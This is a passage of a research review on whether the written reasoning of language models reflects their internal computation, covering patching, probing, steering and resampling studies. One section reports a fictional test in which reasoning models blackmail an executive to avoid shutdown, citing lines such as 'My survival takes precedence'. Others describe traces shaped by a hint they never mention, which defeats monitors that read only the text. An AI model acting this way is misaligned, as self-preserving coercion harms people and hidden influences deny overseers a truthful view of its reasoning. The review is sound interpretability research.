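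Changing a single written step often seems to leave the answer unchanged. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) tested several interventions on single steps, including deleting the step and replacing its hidden states with averages from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, none meaningfully affected whether the chain was enough to give the correct answer. The paper attributes this to redundancy and intervenes on groups of steps in its main experiments.

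The True-Thinking Score reduces this masking by altering the context, which damages earlier copies of a result. The pruning experiment is also some evidence against widespread masking, because removing half the trace at once should have done more harm if many low-scoring steps had been substitutes for each other. But later steps tend to score higher, so the pruned traces probably kept the lines that stated the result, and the model may have needed little else.

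A step can also have no effect because something outside the trace has already determined the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) uses a related measure, self-advantage, which is high for steps that are critical to the final answer. A low value can mean either that the outcome was overdetermined or that the step contained nothing useful. When given a question with a hint about the answer, the small model Qwen3-1.7B mostly wrote traces in which no step was consequential. The hint alone may have determined the answer.

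Such effects are hard to detect when the answer's probability is already close to 1. Suppose a step raises that probability from 0.990 to 0.999 in the intact context and has no effect in the altered one. The odds of the answer rise about tenfold, from 99:1 to 999:1, but the True-Thinking Score is only ½ (0.009 + 0) = 0.0045, below the threshold of 0.005. In a far more extreme published example, a Nemotron model simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x, then wrote out the algebra again as a check. Altering the check changed the probability of cot x by less than 10⁻¹¹ in both contexts. The probability must have been almost fixed before the check began, so the experiment cannot show whether the model redid the algebra internally.

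### Steps without numbers

Shifting the numbers in a step by a few units barely changes its wording or length, but this doesn't work for steps without numbers, so Zhao and colleagues delete those instead. The scores for a calculation and for a sentence like "Wait, is that right?" therefore come from different experiments. The first compares right numbers with wrong ones, and the second compares keeping the sentence with deleting it.

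The altered context has a similar gap because only its numbers change. If an earlier step gives the plan in words, such as converting everything to decimals first, the model can still follow that plan to the right answer. The step being scored will then seem less important than it would if the plan were also missing.

Larger edits would not solve the problem. On multistep arithmetic, Jia and Mu found that errors propagated about as often when they added 1 to a number (68.1%) as when they doubled it and added 3 (64.5%). Propagation depended on whether the edit damaged the calculation. In boolean logic and object counting, errors propagated slightly less often after number edits than after false statements.

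Numbers are rare in questions about everyday knowledge, so Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 subtly distort each step instead. For example, it changed "bookstores" to "train stations" in a sentence about where people buy magazines. Most steps again had low scores and a few had high ones, so this pattern does not depend entirely on editing numbers.

### Letting the model write the alternatives

An altered step is text that the model probably would not have written. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by resampling. They return to the point just before a sentence and let the model continue 100 times, usually with a sentence that differs from the original. They compare the answers with those from 100 continuations that keep the original sentence. Both sets start from the same earlier text, and chance determines which sentence the model writes next, so the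 comparison resembles a randomised experiment.

If a new sentence has nearly the same meaning as the original, the comparison reveals little. The researchers therefore keep only continuations in which an automatic measure of similarity finds that the meaning has changed. They define the importance of a sentence S as

importance(S) = D_KL [ p(answer | different sentence) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. If 80% of continuations answer 19 with the sentence and 30% do without it, and the rest answer 20, the importance is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2) ≈ 0.58.

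Bogdan and colleagues applied this to a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. Sentences that state a plan and sentences that express uncertainty or backtrack had the highest importance, above those that recall facts or perform calculations. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1 showed the same pattern.

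Forced answering gave a different ranking on the same traces, with calculations at the top. This is because calculations often follow predictably from a plan. The forced answer changes once a calculation's result appears in the trace, while resampling identifies the earlier sentence that led the model to do the calculation.

One problem asked how many binary digits are needed for the hexadecimal number 66666. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was initially heading toward the answer 20. This is wrong because the first digit, 6, is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero does not count. At sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal (419,430) and then to binary, which gives the correct answer, 19. Resampling showed a large rise in accuracy at that sentence. Forced answering did not detect this effect because the model had not yet carried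 out the method it had chosen.

The True-Thinking Score has the same limitation because it also relies on forced answers. A plan that determines everything after it can still score close to zero if the model cannot yet give the answer with or without the plan. Some of the steps that Zhao and colleagues count as decorative may be plans like this.

The resampling results for verbal markers are mixed. Backtracking sentences, which often begin with "wait", belong to one of the two most important categories. Self-checking sentences had lower importance but use much of the same vocabulary, so a keyword count combines the two. Resampling also replaces a whole sentence, so high importance does not show that the word "wait" itself affected the answer.

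One trace shows that a doubt can change the later text without leading to a correction. The question was how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. The model counted 187 fours and 98 eights, one four too few, and got 89 instead of 90. It then wrote that this seemed "quite a large difference". That sentence raised the probability of several later checks by 25–32 percentage points each. In one of those checks, the model went back over the hundreds place, but the missing 4 was in the units place, and the trace ended with a wrong answer.

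The researchers studied only 20 traces and picked problems on which the model was often undecided, where a single sentence can affect the answer most. They also left out everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer, which is where much of the confirmation that other studies call decorative appears. A large share of the steps in traces for easier problems could therefore still be decorative.

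### Ideas that return

Redundancy is also a problem for resampling, because a model may write the same idea a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resample repeatedly until an idea no longer reappears, and call the number of attempts the idea's resilience. They then calculate importance using only continuations in which the idea never appears.

Macar and colleagues applied the method to a fictional test in which an AI system learns that a company is about to shut it down and finds compromising information about the executive in charge. In traces that led to blackmail, four reasoning models sometimes wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." Removing these sentences usually took one to four attempts and hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail (an importance of about 0.001–0.003). Sentences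 in which the models planned the threat had more influence. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival were rationalisations, although they do not regard the result as definitive.

The finding about plans needs more caution than the one about survival. A model that sends a threat will nearly always have written a plan for it, so keeping only the continuations without a plan selects those that were already less likely to end in blackmail. This selection explains part of the high importance of planning sentences, and it means the comparison no longer has the advantage of a randomised experiment.

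The same researchers tested how much artificial edits distort the results. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, a pause or an ethical concern, such as "But is that ethical?", into the blackmail traces. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces had little effect on the outcome. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model generated at that point had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail entirely. The model continued as if the sentence were not there in 24.5% of cases when the sentence was written by hand, compared with 11.4% when the model had generated it.

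In mathematics, the model instead ignored fewer handwritten sentences (9.2%) than sentences of its own (32.3%). Artificial edits can therefore understate how much text influences decisions, but there is less reason to think they do so for the mathematical traces that Zhao and colleagues mainly apply their score to.

Macar and colleagues also used resampling to study influences that a trace never mentions. They gave a distilled R1 model MMLU questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they chose a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the beginning of that trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The written reasoning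 therefore passed on the hint's influence even when the hint was absent from the prompt, although the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

Across all the traces, the model also wrote "wait" 30% less often when it had received a hint. Macar and colleagues interpret this as a bias in the model's decisions about when to backtrack. Here the word count reflected a hidden influence on the reasoning, but a reader who saw only the lower count could just as easily have concluded that the question was easy.

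## Whether internal states carry what a written step says

Editing a written step can show that the answer depends on the text, but it doesn't show which internal states carry the step's content forward. To find out, researchers leave the words in place and change the hidden states the model computes for them.

### Activation patching

The standard method is activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves some of the hidden states, and substitutes them for the corresponding states in a run on the Colosseum prompt. If the model now gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Rome", those states carried the identity of the landmark. The prompts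 differ only in the landmark, so swapping states that record only the language or the topic has no effect.

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) applied this to steps that a model had written itself. Each problem listed facts about invented words, which the model could not know from training, and asked it to follow a chain of two to six of them. A two-hop problem might look like this (the words here are made up for illustration):

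> The dax of Blick is Grunkum. The wug of Grunkum is Tovel. The wug of Prendo is Sarn. What is the wug of the dax of Blick?

The model writes "Step 1: Grunkum", "Step 2: Tovel" and "Answer: Tovel". The test of step 1 then has four stages:

1. Change one fact, so that the dax of Blick is Prendo, and run the model on this counterfactual problem. It now writes "Step 1: Prendo".
2. Save the hidden states at the tokens of "Prendo" at one layer.
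3. Go back to the original problem and the original text, and replace the hidden states at "Grunkum" with the saved ones.
4. Let the model continue from there.

A model that uses the patched states should look up the wug of Prendo and answer "Sarn". Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane counted a step as load-bearing only if the answer changed to the predicted word. A patch that merely disrupts the model could produce any wrong answer, so it would rarely produce the predicted one.

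They used only runs in which the model had answered correctly in the required format, which left 224 of 250 problems for Qwen3-4B. Patching at layer 8 flipped the answer to the predicted word in 76.9% of 851 tests. Patching the same states in at a random position did so in 11.3%. To set a ceiling, they patched the fact in the prompt instead of the written step and let the model rewrite the whole trace, which worked in 83% of cases. They report that patching the steps reached about 96% of this ceiling, although 76.9 is 93% of 83. Patches made after the model had given its answer never changed it.

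The effect of changing the step was strongest in the early and middle layers and had disappeared by layer 20 of 36, apparently because the necessary information from the step had already reached later tokens at lower layers.

For Qwen3-4B, the rate stayed between 75% and 79% at every chain length. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 68.4% at two hops to 29.7% at six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that the weaker model's steps become decorative as problems get harder. This seems to contradict Jia and Mu, who found that planted errors reached the answer more often on harder tasks.

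The scoring rules can explain much of this conflict. Jia and Mu counted any wrong answer as error propagation, so a model that makes many mistakes scores high. Such a model would score low under Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's rule, which required one particular answer that the model can reach only by getting the remaining lookups right. Even when they edited the text itself, Qwen3-1.7B reached the predicted answer less than half the time at six hops. Part of its decline may therefore come from failed lookups, even though it used the earlier step. It also produced usable runs for only 120 of the 250 problems, and probably few of those were long chains.

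### Why text editing gives higher scores

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also ran the usual text-editing test on the same steps, replacing "Grunkum" with "Prendo". For Qwen3-4B, this changed the answer to the predicted word in 88.2% of cases. In the matched comparison, 111 steps passed only the editing test and 14 passed only the patching test, a gap of 11.4 percentage points.

The editing score exceeded the patching score by 20.2 points at two hops and 6.6 at six. Since the patching score hardly changed with length, the editing score must have been at least 95% on the shortest chains and about 82–86% on the longest. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane warn that editing overstates how much the model relies on its steps, especially on easy problems where the reasoning looks most fluent.

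Editing a written step can overstate how much the model relies on it, because the edited transcript contradicts the facts in the prompt. The model may follow the new word because it is there, even if without the edit it would have reached the next step some other way. The edit then shows that the model can use the written step, but doesn't show that it normally does.

The gap could also arise because patching is the weaker intervention. Editing a word changes the hidden states at every layer, while a patch at layer 8 leaves the original word's states below that layer unchanged, and later tokens can still attend to them. Patching at the input would be the same as replacing the word, so the two tests should agree there if both words have the same number of tokens. The patching score was still only 78.3% at layer 4, so much of the gap must arise in the first few layers or from words of unequal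 length, which the researchers had to truncate. Text editing also scored about 5 points above the intended ceiling of 83%.

Which score is better depends on the claim. If the model rereads an edited word and changes its answer, the written step has affected the answer, and text editing measures this effect directly. Patching supports the more specific claim that middle-layer states at the step's tokens carry its content.

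Neither score is strong evidence about ordinary reasoning traces. In the lookup task, the model must go through every intermediate word and is prompted to write each one down. A mathematics problem can often be solved in several ways, and the written solution often repeats a result. The lookup traces also contain no checks, doubts or second attempts, so the 76.9% figure applies to intermediate results, not to verbal markers.

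### Other causal audits

In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) report a score of exactly zero for Qwen3-4B, the model in which Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found most steps load-bearing. At each layer, they replaced the hidden states at the reasoning tokens with states from a prompt without reasoning, and measured how far the log-probability of a given answer fell. They then did the same at an equal number of random other tokens. If the falls are *r* and *c*, their index is

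CMI = max(0, r − c) / (r + c)

with very small falls set to zero. If patching the reasoning costs 3 units and patching random tokens costs 1, the index is 0.5. If both cost 3, it is zero, although the reasoning matters just as much as before. Random tokens can include the question itself, so the control can easily be as damaging as the test.

The model had not written the reasoning. For the main results, the researchers took 20 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, a general-knowledge set, and put that set's own facts and sub-questions into the prompt. The prompt without reasoning was shorter, so it had no matching reasoning tokens to supply the replacement states. On TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions, the "reasoning" was only the sentence "Let's think step by step", so there was no reasoning to bypass. The paper nevertheless describes the result there, an index near zero for almost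 every question, as near-total bypass.

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues caution that a low score at a late layer may only mean that the model has already moved the information elsewhere. This is consistent with the layer pattern in the lookup task but can't explain a zero at every layer. Their summary also lists identical figures for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, including the number of layers, which suggests a copying error. The zero for Qwen3-4B is therefore weak evidence against the lookup result.

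In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) told a model to answer GSM8K problems without showing any steps, then patched in the hidden state of a single token from a trace in which the model had reasoned step by step. Without patching, Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of the problems directly and 84.6% with step-by-step reasoning. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch led to the right answer, often even when the trace that supplied the state had ended in a wrong answer.

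That figure counts a problem as recovered if any patch works. Patching every second layer of a 32-layer model gives 1,600 possible patches for a 100-token trace. If each had an independent 1 in 200 chance of success, at least one would succeed in 99.97% of problems. The success rate of individual patches is more informative. It was roughly 18–33%, depending on the layer. When random vectors of the same length replaced the successful states, 20.7% of the replacements still produced the right answer.

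The successful states do not seem to contain finished results. Patches from verbs worked 41.8% of the time in Llama, while patches from the numbers entering a calculation worked only 13.2% of the time. Patches from the first quarter of the trace worked more often than patches from the last quarter (33.6% against 22.0%), although the model has computed less early in the trace. Patches from verbs and names also often led the model to write out its reasoning. A simple explanation is that these states switch the model back to working step by step, and it then solves the problem in the new text. The experiment shows that a state at an ordinary word can influence a whole solution, but it does not show that the state already contained the solution.

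*Breaking the Chain*, by Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), edits text instead of hidden states, but also predicts the new answer in advance. It uses tasks in which a fixed rule turns a written structure into a decision. In one, the model marks each item of a grading rubric as true or false and then gives the total score, so flipping an item changes the correct total by a known amount. The other tasks are checking claims with yes-or-no questions, checking statements against tables, and tracing a short program line by line.

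The tests covered twelve models, with the built-in reasoning mode switched off in those that had one. In fact-checking, a model's decision agreed with its own written answers about 70% of the time on average, but it agreed both before and after an edit only about 46% of the time. This drop of about 24 points was similar for program traces, but smaller for rubrics (18 points) and tables (7 points).

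The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave an output that matched its own program trace in 74% of cases but followed an edited trace in only 17%. It had access to the program and probably computed the output from that. Many of the edits put an error into a correct trace, so ignoring them can be sensible. Still, a trace can match the answer even when the model didn't derive the answer from the trace.

When the researchers had the model pass the written structure to an external program that computed the decision, the drop shrank to less than 3 points in most cases. They attribute much of the original drop to the difficulty of applying the rule, and the drop on program traces to models bypassing the trace. Using the external program cannot fully separate these causes, because it makes the decision depend on whatever structure the model copies into it.

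Training can make a model's text and answer much more consistent without making the answer depend more on the text. Somov and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to prefer answers that followed the edited structure. In fact-checking, accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, and agreement between the model's decision and its written answers rose from 72% to 93%. But the share of cases that agreed both before and after an edit fell from 31% to 29%.

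### A verification mechanism

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a very simple task to examine the moment at which a model declares a result right or wrong, which none of these audits did. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the Countdown number puzzle with the same kind of reinforcement learning as DeepSeek's R1-Zero. The trained model settled into a fixed format. Asked to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, it tried one combination after another, writing "(not 28)" after each failure and "(this works)" when it reached 40 × 14 / 20.

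The researchers could therefore locate the exact token before each verdict. They trained a probe on the hidden states at that token to predict whether the next word would be "this" or "not". After the first few layers, the probe was usually over 90% accurate. Adding the probe's directions to the hidden states could make the model accept a wrong solution or reject a right one.

They then looked for the parts of the model that push hidden states in those directions. Besides attention, each layer has a large set of fixed vectors that it adds to the hidden state in varying amounts. Many of the vectors closest to the probe's directions corresponded to words such as "success", "correct" and "failed", some of them in Chinese. Switching off the vectors for success made "this" less likely, but it usually remained the most likely next word, so these vectors were only part of the mechanism.

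The other part was in attention. Each layer performs attention through parallel units called heads, and this model has 576 in total. When the model reached a correct result, 33 of them put at least a tenth of their attention on the target number in the prompt. When Lee and colleagues disabled these 33 heads in 300 problems that the model had previously solved, it almost always failed to accept the correct solution and kept searching. They then ranked the heads by how strongly their weights would activate the success vectors. Disabling just three heads in layer 17 had nearly the same effect, and the activations of the success vectors mostly fell to around zero or below.

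Here the model's words match its internal mechanism. The model compares its result with the target, the comparison activates the vectors for success, and the model writes "(this works)". Counting these verdicts in the trained model would give a fair count of its internal comparisons.

The operation compares a result with a number already in the prompt, which is less than the word "verification" suggests. Most reasoning tasks don't state the correct answer in the question. On its own, the comparison also wouldn't reveal an arithmetic mistake on the way to 28. Lee and colleagues found that other small sets of heads could disable the check too, and they claim to have found critical components of a circuit, not all of it.

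The same method gave a less clear-cut result in a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers gave it worked examples so that it would follow the Countdown format, and disabled 351 of its 1,920 heads. The model usually rejected the correct solution at first but then recovered, with remarks such as "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Some other part of the model could evidently still make the comparison. In such a trace, a count of keywords like "wait" would go up because part of the verification mechanism had failed.

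Another internal check relied on matching numbers. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, gave four small models short worked solutions to sums such as 5 + 8 and had them finish a sentence saying whether the solution was valid. Using an approximation to activation patching, they found that the verdict depended heavily on what they call consistency heads, which compare numbers in different parts of the solution. This comparison can reveal an error if the solution gives 5 + 8 as 13 and then the number of Jane's apples as 16, but not if it gives 16 both times.

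The models could add these numbers, but did so mainly in higher layers, after the middle layers had produced the verdict. When Bertolazzi and colleagues added states from the higher layers to lower ones, the models became much better at detecting errors. A verdict of "valid" can therefore reflect a check that took place inside the model, even if the model did not redo the sum.

### Confidence and the word "wait"

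Outside such fixed formats, the usual sign of a check is a word like "wait" after an answer. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, tested whether these words depend on the model's confidence. Whenever one of three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models stated an answer, they appended a request to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then took the difference between the average hidden states for high- and low-confidence answers as a direction for confidence.

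They then removed the confidence question and added this direction to the hidden state at the end of a stated answer. The probability that the next word was "wait", "but", "hmm" or similar fell by 22–34 percentage points, and subtracting the direction raised it by 36–42 points. A direction built from the difference between final and earlier answers changed this probability about as much, but barely affected the stated confidence. The confidence direction must therefore represent more than a tendency to write "wait".

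This is some of the best evidence that a common verbal marker responds to an internal state, but the state alone doesn't determine the word. Within a trace, stated confidence correlated only weakly with whether the model stopped at that answer (0.22, where the maximum possible with such uneven data was 0.57). *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) similarly found a direction that makes a reasoning model write "wait" but does not fully explain backtracking.

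Low confidence also doesn't mean that the answer is likely to change. The three models stated an answer about eight times per trace on average, but 84–89% of traces contained only one distinct answer. When Cheng and colleagues kept adding the confidence direction after a mid-trace answer, the models stated 4.2 fewer answers and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens with little loss of accuracy, so many of the checks that lower confidence triggers were evidently unnecessary. Consistent with this, *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that probes could predict from the hidden states whether an intermediate answer was correct, but the models often kept rechecking correct answers.

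### Steering whether a model uses a step

Zhao and colleagues tried to control whether a model uses a step that is already in its trace. They built a direction in the same way, from steps with high and low True-Thinking Scores. They then added or subtracted it at every token of a chosen step, at a single layer, in two tests:

- In the engagement test, the model gives the right answer despite a step with altered numbers. If adding the direction makes the answer wrong, the model may have started using the step.
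- In the disengagement test, an altered step has misled the model. If subtracting the direction restores the right answer, the model has stopped following the step.

The table gives the percentage of MATH answers that flipped, at the best layer for each method. The direction came from a different set of problems, and the random vectors had the same length as it.

| Model | Engage: random | Engage: direction | Disengage: random | Disengage: direction |
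|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 (distilled from R1) | 2.0 | 49.8 | 30.2 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1 | 5.0 | 14.0 | 47.9 | 54.2 |
| Nemotron | 21.5 | 59.5 | 44.6 | 56.3 |

Random vectors often made a model stop following a step, perhaps because any disturbance can make the altered numbers harder to use. The engagement results are more informative for Qwen and Nemotron, where random vectors had much less effect than the direction. But this test accepts any wrong answer. Requiring the answer that the altered step implies, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did, would show more clearly that the model had used the step's content. The change in attention supports Zhao and colleagues' interpretation, since attention to the step rose by an average of 193% when they added the direction and fell by 32% when they subtracted it.

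They also tested steering on cases in which the trace contained a correct self-verification, but the model followed incorrect earlier steps and gave a wrong answer. Adding the direction to the tokens of the check recovered the right answer in up to about 51% of cases. The text was the same before and after steering, so counting verifications would give the same result whether or not the model used the check.

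Jia and Mu had much less success. They took the direction for error propagation from a probe on Gemma's hidden states and added it during generation. Across 11,556 generations, this didn't reliably change the outcome at any layer or strength they tried, and it worked no better than random directions. None of 726 silent bypasses changed type. When they combined eight directions at the strongest setting, 14 of 57 error-following continuations (24.6%) changed type, but bypasses still rarely did.

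The two experiments differ in ways that could account for this. Zhao and colleagues built their direction from steps whose influence they had measured by intervention, applied it to the tokens of one step, and read off the answer immediately. Jia and Mu built theirs from the LLM judge's unstable labels and tried to change how the model continued writing. Their probe for bypasses agreed with human judgments 66.7% of the time, compared with 60.6% for always guessing "bypass". Even an accurate probe might not provide a way to control the model, because hidden states can contain information that the model does not use.

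## Performative reasoning: answers readable before they are written

If a probe can read a model's final answer from its hidden states before the model starts comparing the options, the written comparison may have done little to produce that answer. Researchers call text performative reasoning when it reads as deliberation but the model already assigns high confidence to its answer. To measure how common this is, they track the final answer through unaltered reasoning traces and note when the text first reveals it.

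### Three ways to predict the answer

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces at many points and compared three ways of predicting the model's final answer from the part before the cut. They tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, on four-option questions from a corrected version of MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and from the harder GPQA-Diamond.

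The simplest kind of probe scores each option with a learned weighted sum of the numbers in one token's hidden state. On MMLU this predicted R1's answer only 31.9% of the time, little better than guessing, apparently because no single token reliably carries the answer. Boppana and colleagues therefore used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token's state and makes a prediction from the combination. They cut traces at random points and trained the probe to predict, from all the tokens before the cut, the letter the model finally chose, whether or not it was correct. Averaged over all positions in the test traces, the probe predicted this letter 88.0% of the time.

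For forced answering, the researchers closed the model's thinking section at the cutoff point, wrote the opening of its answer, and measured the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. This method needs no training, but it gives the model a few extra forward passes for further computation.

The third method was a monitor, a separate language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that received only the text. It was instructed to infer from phrases such as "this seems correct" which option the model was likely to choose, without solving the question itself. It was to reply "N/A" if the text had not yet shown a preference, and to treat a passage that only goes through the options as neutral.

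On MMLU, the probe and forced answering did well from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor caught up only later. Some probes on R1 did clearly better than chance while the model was still processing the question. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods did poorly at first and improved gradually.

### The performativity rate

Boppana and colleagues summarise this pattern in a performativity rate. They plot the accuracy of each method against the position in the trace, smooth the curves, and compare their slopes at every 5% of the trace:

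performativity rate = |ΔProbe − ΔMonitor|

Here Δ is the average slope. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 75% to 95% over a trace and the monitor's from 33% to 95%. The slopes are 0.20 and 0.62 per trace, so the rate is their difference, 0.42. A rate near zero means that each further stretch of text raises both accuracies by about the same amount.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
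|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The researchers conclude that reasoning is often performative on easy questions and genuine on hard ones. This describes R1 well, but gpt-oss-120b's rate of performative reasoning on the harder GPQA-Diamond is still about half its rate on MMLU.

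The rate measures how much the gap between the two methods changes, not how large it is. If the probe always stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor, the rate would be zero, even though the text would lag behind the hidden states throughout. The rate also depends on how cautious the monitor is. A monitor that guessed sooner would start higher, which would lower the rate without any change in the model.

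The probes could also have exaggerated the contrast between the question sets, because Boppana and colleagues trained them on MMLU and applied them to GPQA-Diamond unchanged. The probes' average accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 67.8% for R1 and 50.7% for gpt-oss-120b. But forced answering, which involves no training, gave a similar contrast.

On MMLU, the average accuracy of the best probe also rose with model size, from 55.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 to 73.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one and 88.0% for R1 itself. The same questions are harder for a small model, so it probably has more left to work out when it starts writing. This agrees with Jia and Mu's finding that planted errors reach the answer more often on harder tasks.

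### Twelve assessments and no change in confidence

On an MMLU question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability of over 90% before R1 had written any reasoning. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times without any change in the probe's confidence.

An analyst could count three comparisons in this trace, twelve assessments of an option, or eighteen pairs, depending on the definition. Any of these counts would suggest that the model weighed alternatives extensively, but the probe's output gives no evidence that the weighing affected the choice.

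In another trace, R1 answered a question about what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe at first predicted option B, which would follow from Python 2 syntax, and its confidence rose to 90% after R1 had gone through the options. At step 38, R1 wrote that the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to option C. This trace also compares all the options, so a count of comparisons would not distinguish it from the "New World Order" trace. Boppana and colleagues chose the two cases as illustrations and do not report how often a comparison leaves the probe's confidence unchanged.

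### Markers in confident traces

Boppana and colleagues also found evidence in favour of verbal markers. They had Gemini label three kinds of "inflection point" in the traces: reconsiderations, realisations and backtracks. They listed cues such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "I see now" in the prompt, but asked for only genuine changes of course. They then separated out the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These made up 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces.

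| Inflection points per step (R1, MMLU) | Steadily confident traces | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsiderations | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Realisations | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Backtracks | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Total | 0.020 | 0.045 |

In gpt-oss-120b, the rate was 0.053 markers per step when the probe was steadily confident and 0.096 when it was not. Both models therefore wrote about twice as many markers per step in the second case, which suggests that the markers are more than a habit of style. The length of the traces cannot explain the difference, because these are rates per step.

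The paper's abstract goes further, saying that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief. A twofold difference in rates does not support this. R1's overall rate was 0.038 per step, which implies that the steadily confident traces contained about 28% of all steps and about 15% of all inflection points. For gpt-oss-120b, the same calculation gives about 10% of the inflection points. The remaining group is also not limited to traces with large shifts, because it would include a trace in which confidence stayed at 85% throughout.

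The difference is of little use for classifying a single trace. In 50 steps, R1 would average 1 inflection point if it was steadily confident and about 2.3 if it was not, so a trace with one or two could easily come from either group. The difference is even less useful for comparing models, because gpt-oss-120b produced more inflection points per step when it was steadily confident (0.053) than R1 did when it was not (0.045).

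Question difficulty could explain part of the twofold difference, since the steadily confident traces probably come from easier questions. To separate confidence from difficulty, the researchers would have to compare several attempts at the same question, as d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did for accuracy.

If markers express changes of belief, they should also occur near those changes. Boppana and colleagues defined a shift as a change of 20% in the probability of the leading option from one step to the next, and looked for inflection points in the following ten steps. R1 wrote reconsiderations about twice as often after a shift as in stretches without one on MMLU, but not on GPQA-Diamond. In gpt-oss-120b, reconsiderations followed 59% of shifts on MMLU and appeared in 35% of stretches without a shift, but the relationship was reversed on GPQA-Diamond. The results were equally mixed when the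 researchers looked for shifts after inflection points, and changed substantially with other thresholds and window lengths. They conclude that there is no simple local relationship between inflection points and shifts.

This does not contradict Cheng and colleagues, who made "wait" more likely by lowering a model's internal confidence just before it chose its next word. Boppana and colleagues looked for naturally occurring changes over stretches of ten paragraphs, where many other things can prompt a "wait".

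### Probes before the first word

The "New World Order" probe made a confident prediction before the reasoning began. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) studied this point before the reasoning in five small models not trained as reasoning models. The models wrote a short chain of thought, then answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, an action is socially acceptable, a statement about sports is plausible, or a conclusion follows from some premises.

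Cox and colleagues took the hidden state at the colon of "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. Their probe is simply the difference between two averages, w = μ(yes) − μ(no), where μ(yes) is the average state for questions that the model went on to answer with yes. They scored new questions by how closely the state at the colon pointed along w. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" question, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

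| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Social acceptability | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Sports | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe predicted answers in advance more accurately on tasks that benefited less from written reasoning. On logical deduction, its AUC ranged from 0.688 to 0.878 across the five models, which suggests that much of the answer emerged during the reasoning.

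To test whether the early signal matters, Cox and colleagues added multiples of w to the hidden states while the model wrote. This flipped answers more often than adding random directions of the same length. When pushed towards "plausible", one model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and accepted a false statement about him. The researchers see such inventions as a sign that the early answer can shape the reasoning.

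The steering results are weaker evidence than the probe results. Cox and colleagues also added w at the tokens of the final answer, which, as they acknowledge, may partly have pushed the model towards the answer word itself. Much of the steered reasoning was also faulty. In a sample of 200 steered traces, an LLM judge found 47 in which false premises supported the new answer, 40 in which true premises did not support it, and 108 in which the premises were false and did not support it.

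Reasoning models may also behave differently. In gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b, the AUC was considerably lower on every task except anachronisms, where it exceeded 0.9. Even on that task, steering along w had barely more effect than steering in a random direction. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models depend more on what they write.

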